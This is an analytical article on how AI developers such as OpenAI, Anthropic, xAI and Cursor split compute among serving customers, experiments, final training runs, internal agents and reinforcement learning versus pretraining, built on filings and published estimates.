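| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% | Filed accounts, with free access estimated by Tom's Hardware |

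### Why the serving share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic

Much of the fall at Anthropic came from a drop in serving costs relative to revenue, from 88 cents per dollar in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Revenue grew 14-fold over that time, while serving costs grew 2.3-fold. At the old rate, serving the customers of early 2026 would have cost $14.3 billion, far more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. More efficient models and software probably explain part of the drop. Anthropic also links the rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Spending on that capacity did not change with demand during the period, so when customers arrived faster than expected, Anthropic could serve them with existing chips and earn more revenue from the same spending.

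Capacity limits also held down serving, so the figures leave out sales that Anthropic had no chips for. Amodei's rule that demand decides how much compute goes to serving fits a company with spare chips, but in early 2026 Anthropic had too few and had to choose between customers and research.

Anthropic put about two-thirds of its compute spending into research and internal use, even though each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. That is fairly strong evidence that it expected a lot from research. But keeping a chip for research didn't always mean losing a sale, because some training ran at hours when customers needed less compute, and some chips may have been better suited to training.

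OpenAI has far more people to serve for each dollar it earns. Epoch AI puts its users at around one billion, and *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. That is about $13 per user for the year, less than one month of a $20 subscription. Most users must therefore have paid nothing, but OpenAI still needs chips to answer their questions.

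Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026, according to Sacra. Free access took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, though it had grown faster than paid serving.

Sales through other companies' clouds do not explain the gap. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out the compute behind Microsoft's sales, so counting both companies the same way would raise OpenAI's serving share and widen the gap.

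Anthropic counts staff use of Claude as research, which has the opposite effect. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so part of the growth in "research" compute is inference for engineers. For a rough estimate, suppose that each of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees used $2,400 of Claude per working day at list prices, the amount that OpenAI reports for its median researcher. Over the roughly 125 working days in six months, that comes to $1.6 billion. If running the model costs 15% of the list price, the compute would cost about $240 million, or 4% of Anthropic's research and internal compute in the first half of 2026.

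If employees on average used as much as the heaviest tenth of OpenAI's researchers, whose usage is $23,000 a day or more, the same calculation would give at least 39%. Most employees are unlikely to use that much, but a few people running large numbers of agents can pull the average well above the median. The 4% is therefore probably too low for a company where everyone works like OpenAI's researchers, and too high for one where only the engineers do. The effect on the split between research and serving customers could range from negligible to several percentage points or more, and it will grow as staff hand more of their work to models.

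### Total compute, and what remains unknown for the other developers

Epoch AI also estimates the total compute each of five developers was using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table gives its median estimates and the ranges it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
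| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is based on the best information, because OpenAI has disclosed its compute capacity in gigawatts. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, while capacity in H100-equivalents grew about fourfold a year, or about 17-fold over the two years.

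The amended prospectus allows a rough check on Anthropic's figure. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.56 billion, or 2.08 times compute spending, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. That leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter, a yearly rate of $13.6 billion. At $2 per hour each, this would rent about 775,000 H100-equivalents, less than the bottom of Epoch AI's range. To reach Epoch AI's median, Anthropic would have to pay about $1.30 per hour. It may well pay that little on average, because much of its capacity is Google's and Amazon's own chips under long contracts. If it pays more, Epoch AI has overestimated its compute.

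For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the high estimate of total compute is about two and a half times the low one, because outsiders have to guess the laboratory's share of its parent company's chips. Estimating the split between research and serving requires a second guess about how the laboratory uses that share. It is also unclear what counts as serving at Google, which can build its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software. A Gemini answer inside Search uses compute for a customer, but Google could reasonably assign that compute to Search.

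SpaceXAI's total had the narrowest range at the end of 2025. Since then its parent, SpaceX, has begun renting out large amounts of computing capacity. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

The deal has since grown. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the fee will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December 2026. At $2 per hour each, that would rent 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI was using a year earlier. Even at $4 per hour, it would rent more than a million. These chips belong in Anthropic's total, so counting all of SpaceX's capacity as compute for Grok would greatly overstate what SpaceXAI has for research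 and serving combined. The rental fee doesn't show how SpaceXAI divides the rest between the two.

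## What is research compute spent on besides final training runs?

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three developers they examined: 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's filing does not allow the same estimate because it combines training, other research and staff use of Claude into one amount, according to Tom's Hardware.

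The table turns the shares into dollars.

| Developer and spending period | Research compute | Final runs | Everything else | Everything else, per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million | $7.10 |

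### How Denain and Wu estimated the shares

The totals come from company documents, which for OpenAI are investor documents that journalists saw. The cost of the final runs has to be estimated separately for each model.

Developers pay for compute months before they release the model that used it, so Denain and Wu compare a year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For example, they compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases.

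The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which covers models released from April 2024 to March 2025. The largest of these was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, than about the FLOP used. It therefore assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million. GPT-4.5 alone therefore probably accounts for most of OpenAI's $480 million. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

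Epoch AI had much less information about OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. It assumed that training them took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the RL for these models used much more compute than that, final training runs took a larger share of compute than Epoch AI estimated.

For the Chinese models, Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with the cost formula given earlier, using random draws for the uncertain inputs. In each draw they use the same price and the same utilisation for all the models, on the grounds that both mostly reflect the market at the time. A draw with a high price or low utilisation therefore raises the estimated cost of every model at once, which widens the range of results because errors for different models can't cancel out.

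The result also depends on whether RL utilisation is 5% to 20%, as in the article's main text, or 1% to 10%, as in its appendix. If a model's RL needs a tenth as many FLOP as its pretraining, RL adds about 23% to the cost of pretraining at the middle of the main text's range and about 72% at the middle of the appendix's. For a company that trained only such models, a final-run share of 20% using the main text's range would become 28% using the appendix's, which is still a minority.

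MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million, and that it made up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute. The $18 million is about 56% of the $32 million in the table, probably because medians of skewed estimates don't add up. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

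That lower figure is an underestimate, because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its 32.7% share of the company's 2025 revenue, removing it from both the numerator and the denominator would give about 18%.

Z.ai's figure, by contrast, probably overstates the share spent on final runs, because its disclosed total covers only the fees it paid to outside compute providers and leaves out the equipment it owns or leases.

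### Test runs, synthetic data and models that never come out

None of the three companies has itemised the compute that remains after subtracting the estimated final runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes most of OpenAI's 2024 compute as going to experiments. That is a reasonable shorthand, but the remainder also includes synthetic data, abandoned models, idle chips and any error in the estimates.

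Small-scale test runs probably account for a large part of research compute outside final training runs. A researcher who wants to change how a model is trained will usually train small models with and without the change, then larger ones to see whether the benefit lasts, because the value of a change can depend on scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of an innovation that saves proportionally more compute in larger runs. Developers also do derisking runs before an expensive final run to check that the whole recipe works together.

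*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) uses project logs to measure how compute was spent in developing Moshi, a speech model. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, including work on directions that the researchers later dropped. Training the final models took less than 4%. The rest included debugging and ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributed. Moshi is a single project, so its proportions don't carry over to a company like OpenAI, but they show that the final-run share can be small in measured data as well as in outside estimates.

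Synthetic data may need less compute than its importance suggests. Distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, means training another model on its output, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough. OpenAI's models generated that many tokens for users in about an hour, based on the 100 billion a day that Altman once gave. Synthetic data would take a lot of compute only if developers generated trillions of tokens or threw away most of what their models wrote.

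Failed jobs also use compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, until Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting in about two hours. The company doesn't say how much compute it lost, but the number of jobs suggests that much of a developer's training consists of runs that are never made public.

Whether a run counts as final also depends on what the company does with the model. If a developer drops a model after pretraining it, the compute used for that run moves from the final-run category to other research compute. Meta, for example, reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

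### AI agents as users of research compute

By 2026, the developers' own AI agents were doing a growing part of the work. These models carry out long tasks by writing code, launching runs and reading the results. They use compute for inference when they generate tokens, and the experiments they start need their own chips.

Most of what is known about how research compute is used comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring system processed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, each agent averaged a decision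 about every 80 seconds.

It is hard to estimate compute from the number of agents, because an agent waiting for a test to finish uses almost none. In one project, Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one and let them design the experiments. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents running all month would cost about $500 million. That is about a third of Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the first half of 2026, though the company was spending much more by August. The actual cost could be several times lower if most agents were editing code, or higher if they were launching large training runs.

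The project also shows why small-scale experiments don't remove the need for large-scale ones. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

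Anthropic may have published a direct figure for the agents' share of research compute, but news reports disagree about what its 12% figure measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work took about 6% of research compute in a sample week in July and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, and Soni reads the figures the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute. Soni adds that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. That explanation fits the first reading better, since both figures would then measure safety work, but it does not settle the matter.

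OpenAI reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. By then, OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

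Higher prices may explain some of that growth. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed a steep rise from late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If the newer model has a higher list price, spending would rise even without researchers giving the agents more work.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown a lot. That growth would probably have led to more experiments even without agents.

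Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results. Agents reduce the human time each experiment takes but not the chip time. If that is right, compute becomes the limit on research as agents improve, and experiments will compete harder with final runs and customers for chips. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Both companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in this view, though the growth in their own use is consistent with it.

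### What a large experiment share is evidence of

Using a large share of research compute for experiments fits the view that ideas drive progress. A method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by 20% helps every later training run, so a developer can gain a lot from experiments that use several times as much compute as one final run. If OpenAI thought ideas were running out, it would have had good reason to use more than a tenth of its research compute for final runs.

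Some of the spending, however, is preparation for final runs. A developer might test a recipe by training a series of models, each with a third of the compute of the next, up to a third of the final run's compute. The series would cost half as much as the final run (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on). OpenAI spent $9.40 on everything else for each dollar it spent on final runs, enough for about 19 such series per final run. A developer might run that many to compare recipes, but it would then be looking for new ideas as much as preparing for a run, and an outsider can't separate the two.

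Growth also makes the ratio of experiment spending to final-run spending look larger, because each year's experiments are partly preparation for the next year's larger models. If OpenAI's final runs cost three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, in line with the growth in its power capacity, the 2024 experiments cost only about three times as much as the 2025 runs they helped prepare. Matching spending to releases one quarter later corrects for only a little of this.

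Waste could also explain part of the share. The estimates measure spending, so a chip that sits idle between experiments counts as much as one that is training a model. A company short of chips has a strong incentive to avoid idle ones, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI's researchers had other work waiting. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the chips allocated to RL on that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. The researchers presumably valued this replacement work less, or they would have done it already. The marginal return on experiments can therefore be low even when the average return is high.

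Even if ideas explain most of the share, it doesn't show which stage of training those ideas improve. The $4.5 billion could have gone mainly to better pretraining recipes or mainly to RL methods. Determining whether pretraining or RL is the driver of progress requires a breakdown of the experiments, which OpenAI has not given.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Companies at the frontier have to find out which ideas work. Denain and Wu reason that followers can skip much of this experimentation and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Followers can learn from publications, rumours and competitors' models, and sometimes they only need to know that something is possible.

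There are examples of such copying. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

MiniMax fits the argument, as it has the highest final-run share of the three. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai fits less well because its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is weak evidence that Z.ai used Claude's output too, but Denain and Wu note that the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

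Followers also have reasons to experiment more. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes them to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a large developer may stay with a proven recipe because a failed run costs it more. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, an RL algorithm. A follower that copies a method still has to make it work on its own data and chips. Despite copying, MiniMax and Z.ai both spent several times more on other research compute than on final runs.

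The difference is much larger in absolute terms, with OpenAI spending about 40 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai on research compute outside final runs. Followers clearly manage with far less experimentation, but their final runs are much smaller and their models don't match OpenAI's. The share of spending doesn't show how much of the saving comes from copying.

Three companies are too few to settle this, especially since each figure could change considerably. With Hailuo excluded, MiniMax's 90% range contains the central estimates for the other two. OpenAI is the only frontier developer in the comparison, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of its total. If that model had come out a few months later, outside the window, OpenAI's share would have been about 2% by the midpoint estimate, with no change in how it did research. The companies also sell different products, and their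 figures cover different periods. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive and hope that stock-market filings from other developers will add to it.

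## Has compute for reinforcement learning caught up with compute for pretraining?

Two companies have claimed or hinted that RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a slide that seemed to show RL using as much compute as pretraining. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than pretraining the base model. Neither company made clear what unit of compute it was using. Their comparisons also involved very different pretraining runs, since xAI had pretrained a frontier model itself and Cursor had very probably started from another company's base model.

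Until then, outsiders had thought that RL took much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI, for example, had assumed that RL for OpenAI's o1 and o3 took 1% to 30% of the compute used to pretrain their base models. If xAI started from a similar share, parity in 2025 would mean that its RL compute had grown between threefold and a hundredfold relative to pretraining in about a year.

### What xAI claimed about Grok 4

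While training Grok 3 Reasoning, a version of Grok 3 that used RL to learn to think longer about problems, xAI noticed trends which suggested that it could scale up RL a great deal. It then ran RL for Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Reports of the launch disagree about what grew:

- The Information reported that xAI spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.
- Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, compared Grok 4 with other companies' models. R&D World has him crediting Colossus with ten times more RL compute than any rival model.
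- Elon Musk spoke of training as a whole. In the same article he describes a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which makes "100 times more training than Grok 2". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also reports that training took more than ten times the processing power of the previous version.

Musk's version cannot be right if he meant chip time. Grok 3's pretraining probably used about 100,000 H100s for three months or so, which is 300,000 chip-months. Ten times that is 3 million chip-months. Even if xAI reused Grok 3's pretraining and used the remaining 2.7 million for RL, it would have needed all 200,000 chips for more than a year, but Grok 4 came out about five months after Grok 3.

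Musk probably multiplied the growth in pretraining compute from Grok 2 to Grok 3 by the growth in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If Grok 2 used 10 units of compute, Grok 3 used 100 for pretraining and 10 for RL, and Grok 4 used 100 for each, then RL compute grew tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but total training compute less than doubled. Grok 4 would have used 20 times as much compute as Grok 2, rather than 100 times.

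Ba must have been estimating, because his rivals seldom publish their RL compute. The version in The Information is the most believable of the three, and the only one xAI could have taken from its own records without mixing two kinds of compute.

Even that version doesn't specify what "ten times" measures. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* reports a sixfold gain in xAI's training efficiency. If xAI counted useful work rather than chip time, and the gain applied to RL, chip time for RL grew only about 1.7-fold.

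A tenfold increase in RL compute doesn't by itself show that RL has caught up with pretraining. If RL for Grok 3 used 1% as much compute as pretraining, RL for Grok 4 used 10%. RL would have matched pretraining only if it had started at 10%.

### A reconstruction from the launch slide

People believe RL compute caught up with pretraining compute because of the opening slide of xAI's Grok 4 launch presentation. The slide seemed to show the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and about as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4. Outsiders had little other evidence, because xAI had not published a model card or described how it built Grok 4 when *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* appeared.

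Commenters on an online forum worked out what the slide would mean in FLOP. Their estimate goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining ran on 100,000 H100s for about three months, which is 216 million GPU-hours, and came to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The slide shows parity in chip time, so RL also took 216 million GPU-hours.
3. RL gets about a fifth as many FLOP out of a GPU-hour as pretraining does.
4. RL therefore took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two stages together about 3.6 × 10²⁶.

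The factor of five comes from what xAI charges outside developers for Grok 4, which is $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. Reading uses a chip much as pretraining does, and the model writes tokens during a rollout. A seller pays for chip time whether or not the chip is busy, so the price ratio may roughly track the ratio in utilisation between reading and writing.

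Several facts support this reconstruction. Colossus was big enough, since 216 million GPU-hours of RL would have filled all 200,000 chips for only 45 days. The reconstruction also fits the tenfold claim. RL for Grok 3 would have taken a tenth of the chip time of pretraining and 2% of the FLOP, both within the range that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's early reasoning models. And xAI set the same prices for Grok 3 and Grok 4, as one would expect if they shared a base model or had base models of similar size.

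The model's size is another reason to expect low utilisation. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives 1.7 trillion weights, although xAI has not disclosed the design. At one byte per weight, the model would need 1.7 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes or so of fast memory in a server with eight H200 chips. xAI would have had to split each copy of the model across multiple servers and pass data between them for every token.

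The inference from xAI's slide to parity between RL and pretraining compute is weaker. Presentation slides are often drawn to make a point rather than to scale, and this one was ambiguous. If xAI drew the RL portion only to show that RL had become large, the estimate has no basis. Forum commenters measured parity in chip time because xAI could have reached it more easily in that unit than in the other, which is a sensible guess.

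The price ratio is also only a rough guide to utilisation. Prices include a margin, and a seller can charge more for output tokens simply because customers will pay it. Between batches of rollouts, RL also updates the weights, and that work resembles pretraining.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for two small models trained to reason in Cantonese. In the main RL stage, generating rollouts took 81% of a typical step for the model with 8 billion weights and 87% for the one with 30 billion. If generation runs at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation and everything else runs at the full rate, the whole stage averages 31% to 35% of pretraining's utilisation. A third is probably a little high, because the remaining time also includes moving updated weights between chips.

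The share of time spent writing rollouts varies a good deal. It was only 37% and 23% for the same two models in an earlier RL stage that used much less compute. xAI's rollouts were probably long, so the higher shares are likely the better comparison, but nobody outside the company can check.

The table shows how the result changes if pretraining took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and RL took the same chip time. Two rows use the midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assume in the main text and appendix of their study.

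| Assumption | RL utilisation relative to pretraining | RL FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Wu, appendix | 14% | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Forum estimate from token prices | 20% | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing at a fifth, other work at the full rate | about 33% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Denain and Wu, main text | 43% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

RL compute is less than half of pretraining compute in every row. To match pretraining in FLOP at the forum's utilisation, RL would have needed five times the chip time of pretraining, or all of Colossus for about seven and a half months.

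Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is higher than any of these totals. If pretraining took 3 × 10²⁶, that leaves 2 × 10²⁶ for RL. To do that much RL at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, xAI would have had to use all 200,000 chips for the full five months between the two releases. More likely, RL ran more efficiently than the forum estimate assumes, or Epoch AI's total includes a larger pretraining run.

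Read literally, the slide shows equal chip time for pretraining and RL in Grok 4 alone. xAI seems to have reused Grok 3's pretraining run for Grok 4. If so, and if each model had its own RL, RL took about 10% more chip time than pretraining across the two models.

### Cursor's claim about Composer 1.5

Cursor released its first Composer model in late 2025. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026), Cursor made the next version by applying 20 times more RL to the same pretrained model. Cursor writes that compute for post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model".

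This statement is clearer than xAI's slide, but it still has no unit. Post-training means everything after pretraining, so the total may include some supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. If nearly all of that total was RL, RL for the first Composer had already used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining its base model.

Cursor did not name the base model. Willison had noticed the same omission when the first Composer came out, and he described Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, as evasive when asked about it. In *Composer 2*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quotes a report that the Composer models start from Chinese open models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, which introduces a podcast with a Cursor researcher, also mentions an open-source base. By this account, Cursor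 skipped pretraining to get a useful model to users quickly.

So the pretraining in Cursor's comparison was very probably another company's, and Cursor must have learned its size from outside. Some developers of open models publish the GPU-hours that they used. Where they do not, anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can estimate the compute with a standard formula:

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

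For each token, the model does about two operations per active weight to make its prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections, where active weights are the ones the token uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel blocks, so the active weights can be a small part of the total.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the base model for Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. If Moonshot trained it on 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forum's figure for Grok 3's pretraining is 50 to 160 times larger. The token counts are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong to change the comparison much.

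At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining on this scale would cost roughly $4 million to $11 million. A company like Cursor can spend that much on RL and still use far less RL compute than xAI did for Grok 4. If Composer 1.5 had a base model of this size and its RL used slightly more FLOP than the pretraining, the forum estimate of Grok 4's RL compute would be 10 to 30 times that of Composer 1.5.

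Cursor's ratio is also weak evidence about what Cursor thinks improves models. Moonshot, or whoever made the earlier base, had already done the pretraining, so Cursor's own compute could go only to later training. The ratio therefore depends on how large Cursor's budget was and how large a base it picked. When it announced a training partnership with SpaceX, Cursor wrote that a shortage of compute had held it back. A company in that position may use an open base because it lacks the compute to pretrain a better one.

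### The quarter that came from Kimi

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his statement, and *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) also reports it. Cursor had launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, and Robinson confirmed its use after users found out.

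The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead puts Moonshot's share at a quarter of the pretraining. That would mean Cursor did three times as much pretraining as Moonshot, and the figure would leave out RL. But Robinson's quoted words refer to all the compute behind the model, so the version in the other two articles is safer.

Still, the remaining three-quarters were not all RL. Composer 2 was the first version for which Cursor reported continued pretraining, which is the same kind of computation as ordinary pretraining. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large mix of text, mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks and ran RL on tasks that copied real sessions in its editor. The technical report doesn't give a compute total for continued pretraining or RL.

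RL took more compute than all of Composer 2's pretraining if Cursor's continued pretraining took less than Moonshot's original run. If Moonshot's run counts as 1 unit, the total for Composer 2 is 4 units, of which Cursor contributed 3. If Cursor's continued pretraining took less than 1 unit, all the pretraining together took less than 2, and RL took more than half of the total.

Cursor likely used more compute for RL than for continued pretraining, though it has not confirmed this. Continued pretraining usually covers much less text than the original run. Moonshot, in a statement that Willison reproduces, described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training", which also suggests that RL was the larger part.

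Cursor had a reason to pretrain heavily. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then put all three through an identical RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's own code earned higher rewards in RL. Cursor also has a great deal of text to train on, and it later used trillions of tokens of its own data for another model.

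Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor said 85% of the compute went to additional training and RL, The Decoder reports in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The remaining 15% presumably went to the base model. The 85% again includes extra pretraining, because Cursor followed its recipe for Composer 2 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

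The table uses Moonshot's run as the unit for both models.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's pretraining | 1 (25%) | 1 (15%) |
| Cursor's training, all kinds | 3 (75%) | 5.7 (85%) |
| Total | 4 | 6.7 |
| RL exceeds all pretraining if Cursor's extra pretraining took less than | 1 | 2.3 |

Cursor almost doubled its own training compute between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. If it did the same amount of extra pretraining for both, the whole increase went to RL. RL would then have used more compute than all pretraining in Composer 2.5, including the base model's, if it took more than 22% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that RL had caught up with pretraining in Composer 2.5, and probable that it had in Composer 2, as long as Cursor counted the compute for the base model and for its own training in the same way.

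Compute for reinforcement learning may not have caught up with compute for pretraining. Cursor ran its extra pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips. If Moonshot used older chips, Cursor got more computation from each GPU-hour, so the two companies' GPU-hours can't be meaningfully added. Counting FLOP can also mislead, because Cursor did part of its RL calculations with 4-bit numbers and part with 8-bit numbers. Chips process smaller numbers faster, so the count can rise without more chip time.

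Coding RL also needs computers that GPU-hours and FLOP don't count, though a measure in dollars would. Each rollout gets its own virtual machine, where the model can edit files and run programs, and Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of these at a time on ordinary processors. Cursor also bought the chip time for generating rollouts from another company, Fireworks AI, and it is unclear from Robinson's statement whether he included it. If he left it out, Cursor's real share was above three-quarters.

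Cursor's Composer 2.5 announcement said that the company was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, from scratch instead of from a free base model, using ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later put the increase at ten to twenty times. Ten times the Composer 2.5 total would be 67 of Moonshot's units. For RL to make up half of that, it would have to use about 33 units, nearly six times the most it could have used in Composer 2.5.

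Grok 4.5 appears to be the result. Cursor calls it the first model it trained with SpaceXAI, and says it was newly pretrained, trained further on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, and then trained with RL on problems that leading models fail to solve. Cursor does not say how compute was divided among these stages. Grok 4.5 is the only case that could have shown whether Cursor still prefers RL when it also has to spend compute on pretraining, so that question remains open.

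### Measured GPU-hours from a small open model

Unlike the larger developers, *CantoneseLLM v2* reports compute in a stated unit, GPU-hours, and breaks it down by training stage. The project took models of two sizes, trained them further on Cantonese text, fine-tuned them, and then ran RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times the 327 used for all the other training, which consisted of continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

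Failed attempts used another 775 GPU-hours, which brings the RL total to 2,472, more than seven times the rest. These hours count toward the project's total RL compute but not toward the compute behind the finished model.

A few long rollouts took up most of the time. For the larger model, the average rollout was about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384, and the other chips had to wait for them. Pretraining does not have this problem, because each chip gets a passage of the same length. Checking the answers took almost no time by comparison, at 0.003 hours over 150 steps in the first stage, which used less compute.

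The project's pretraining hours exclude the original pretraining of the models it started from. The larger of these models has 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active. If its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 170,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation. The project's RL on that model took 1,223 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the estimate for its original pretraining.

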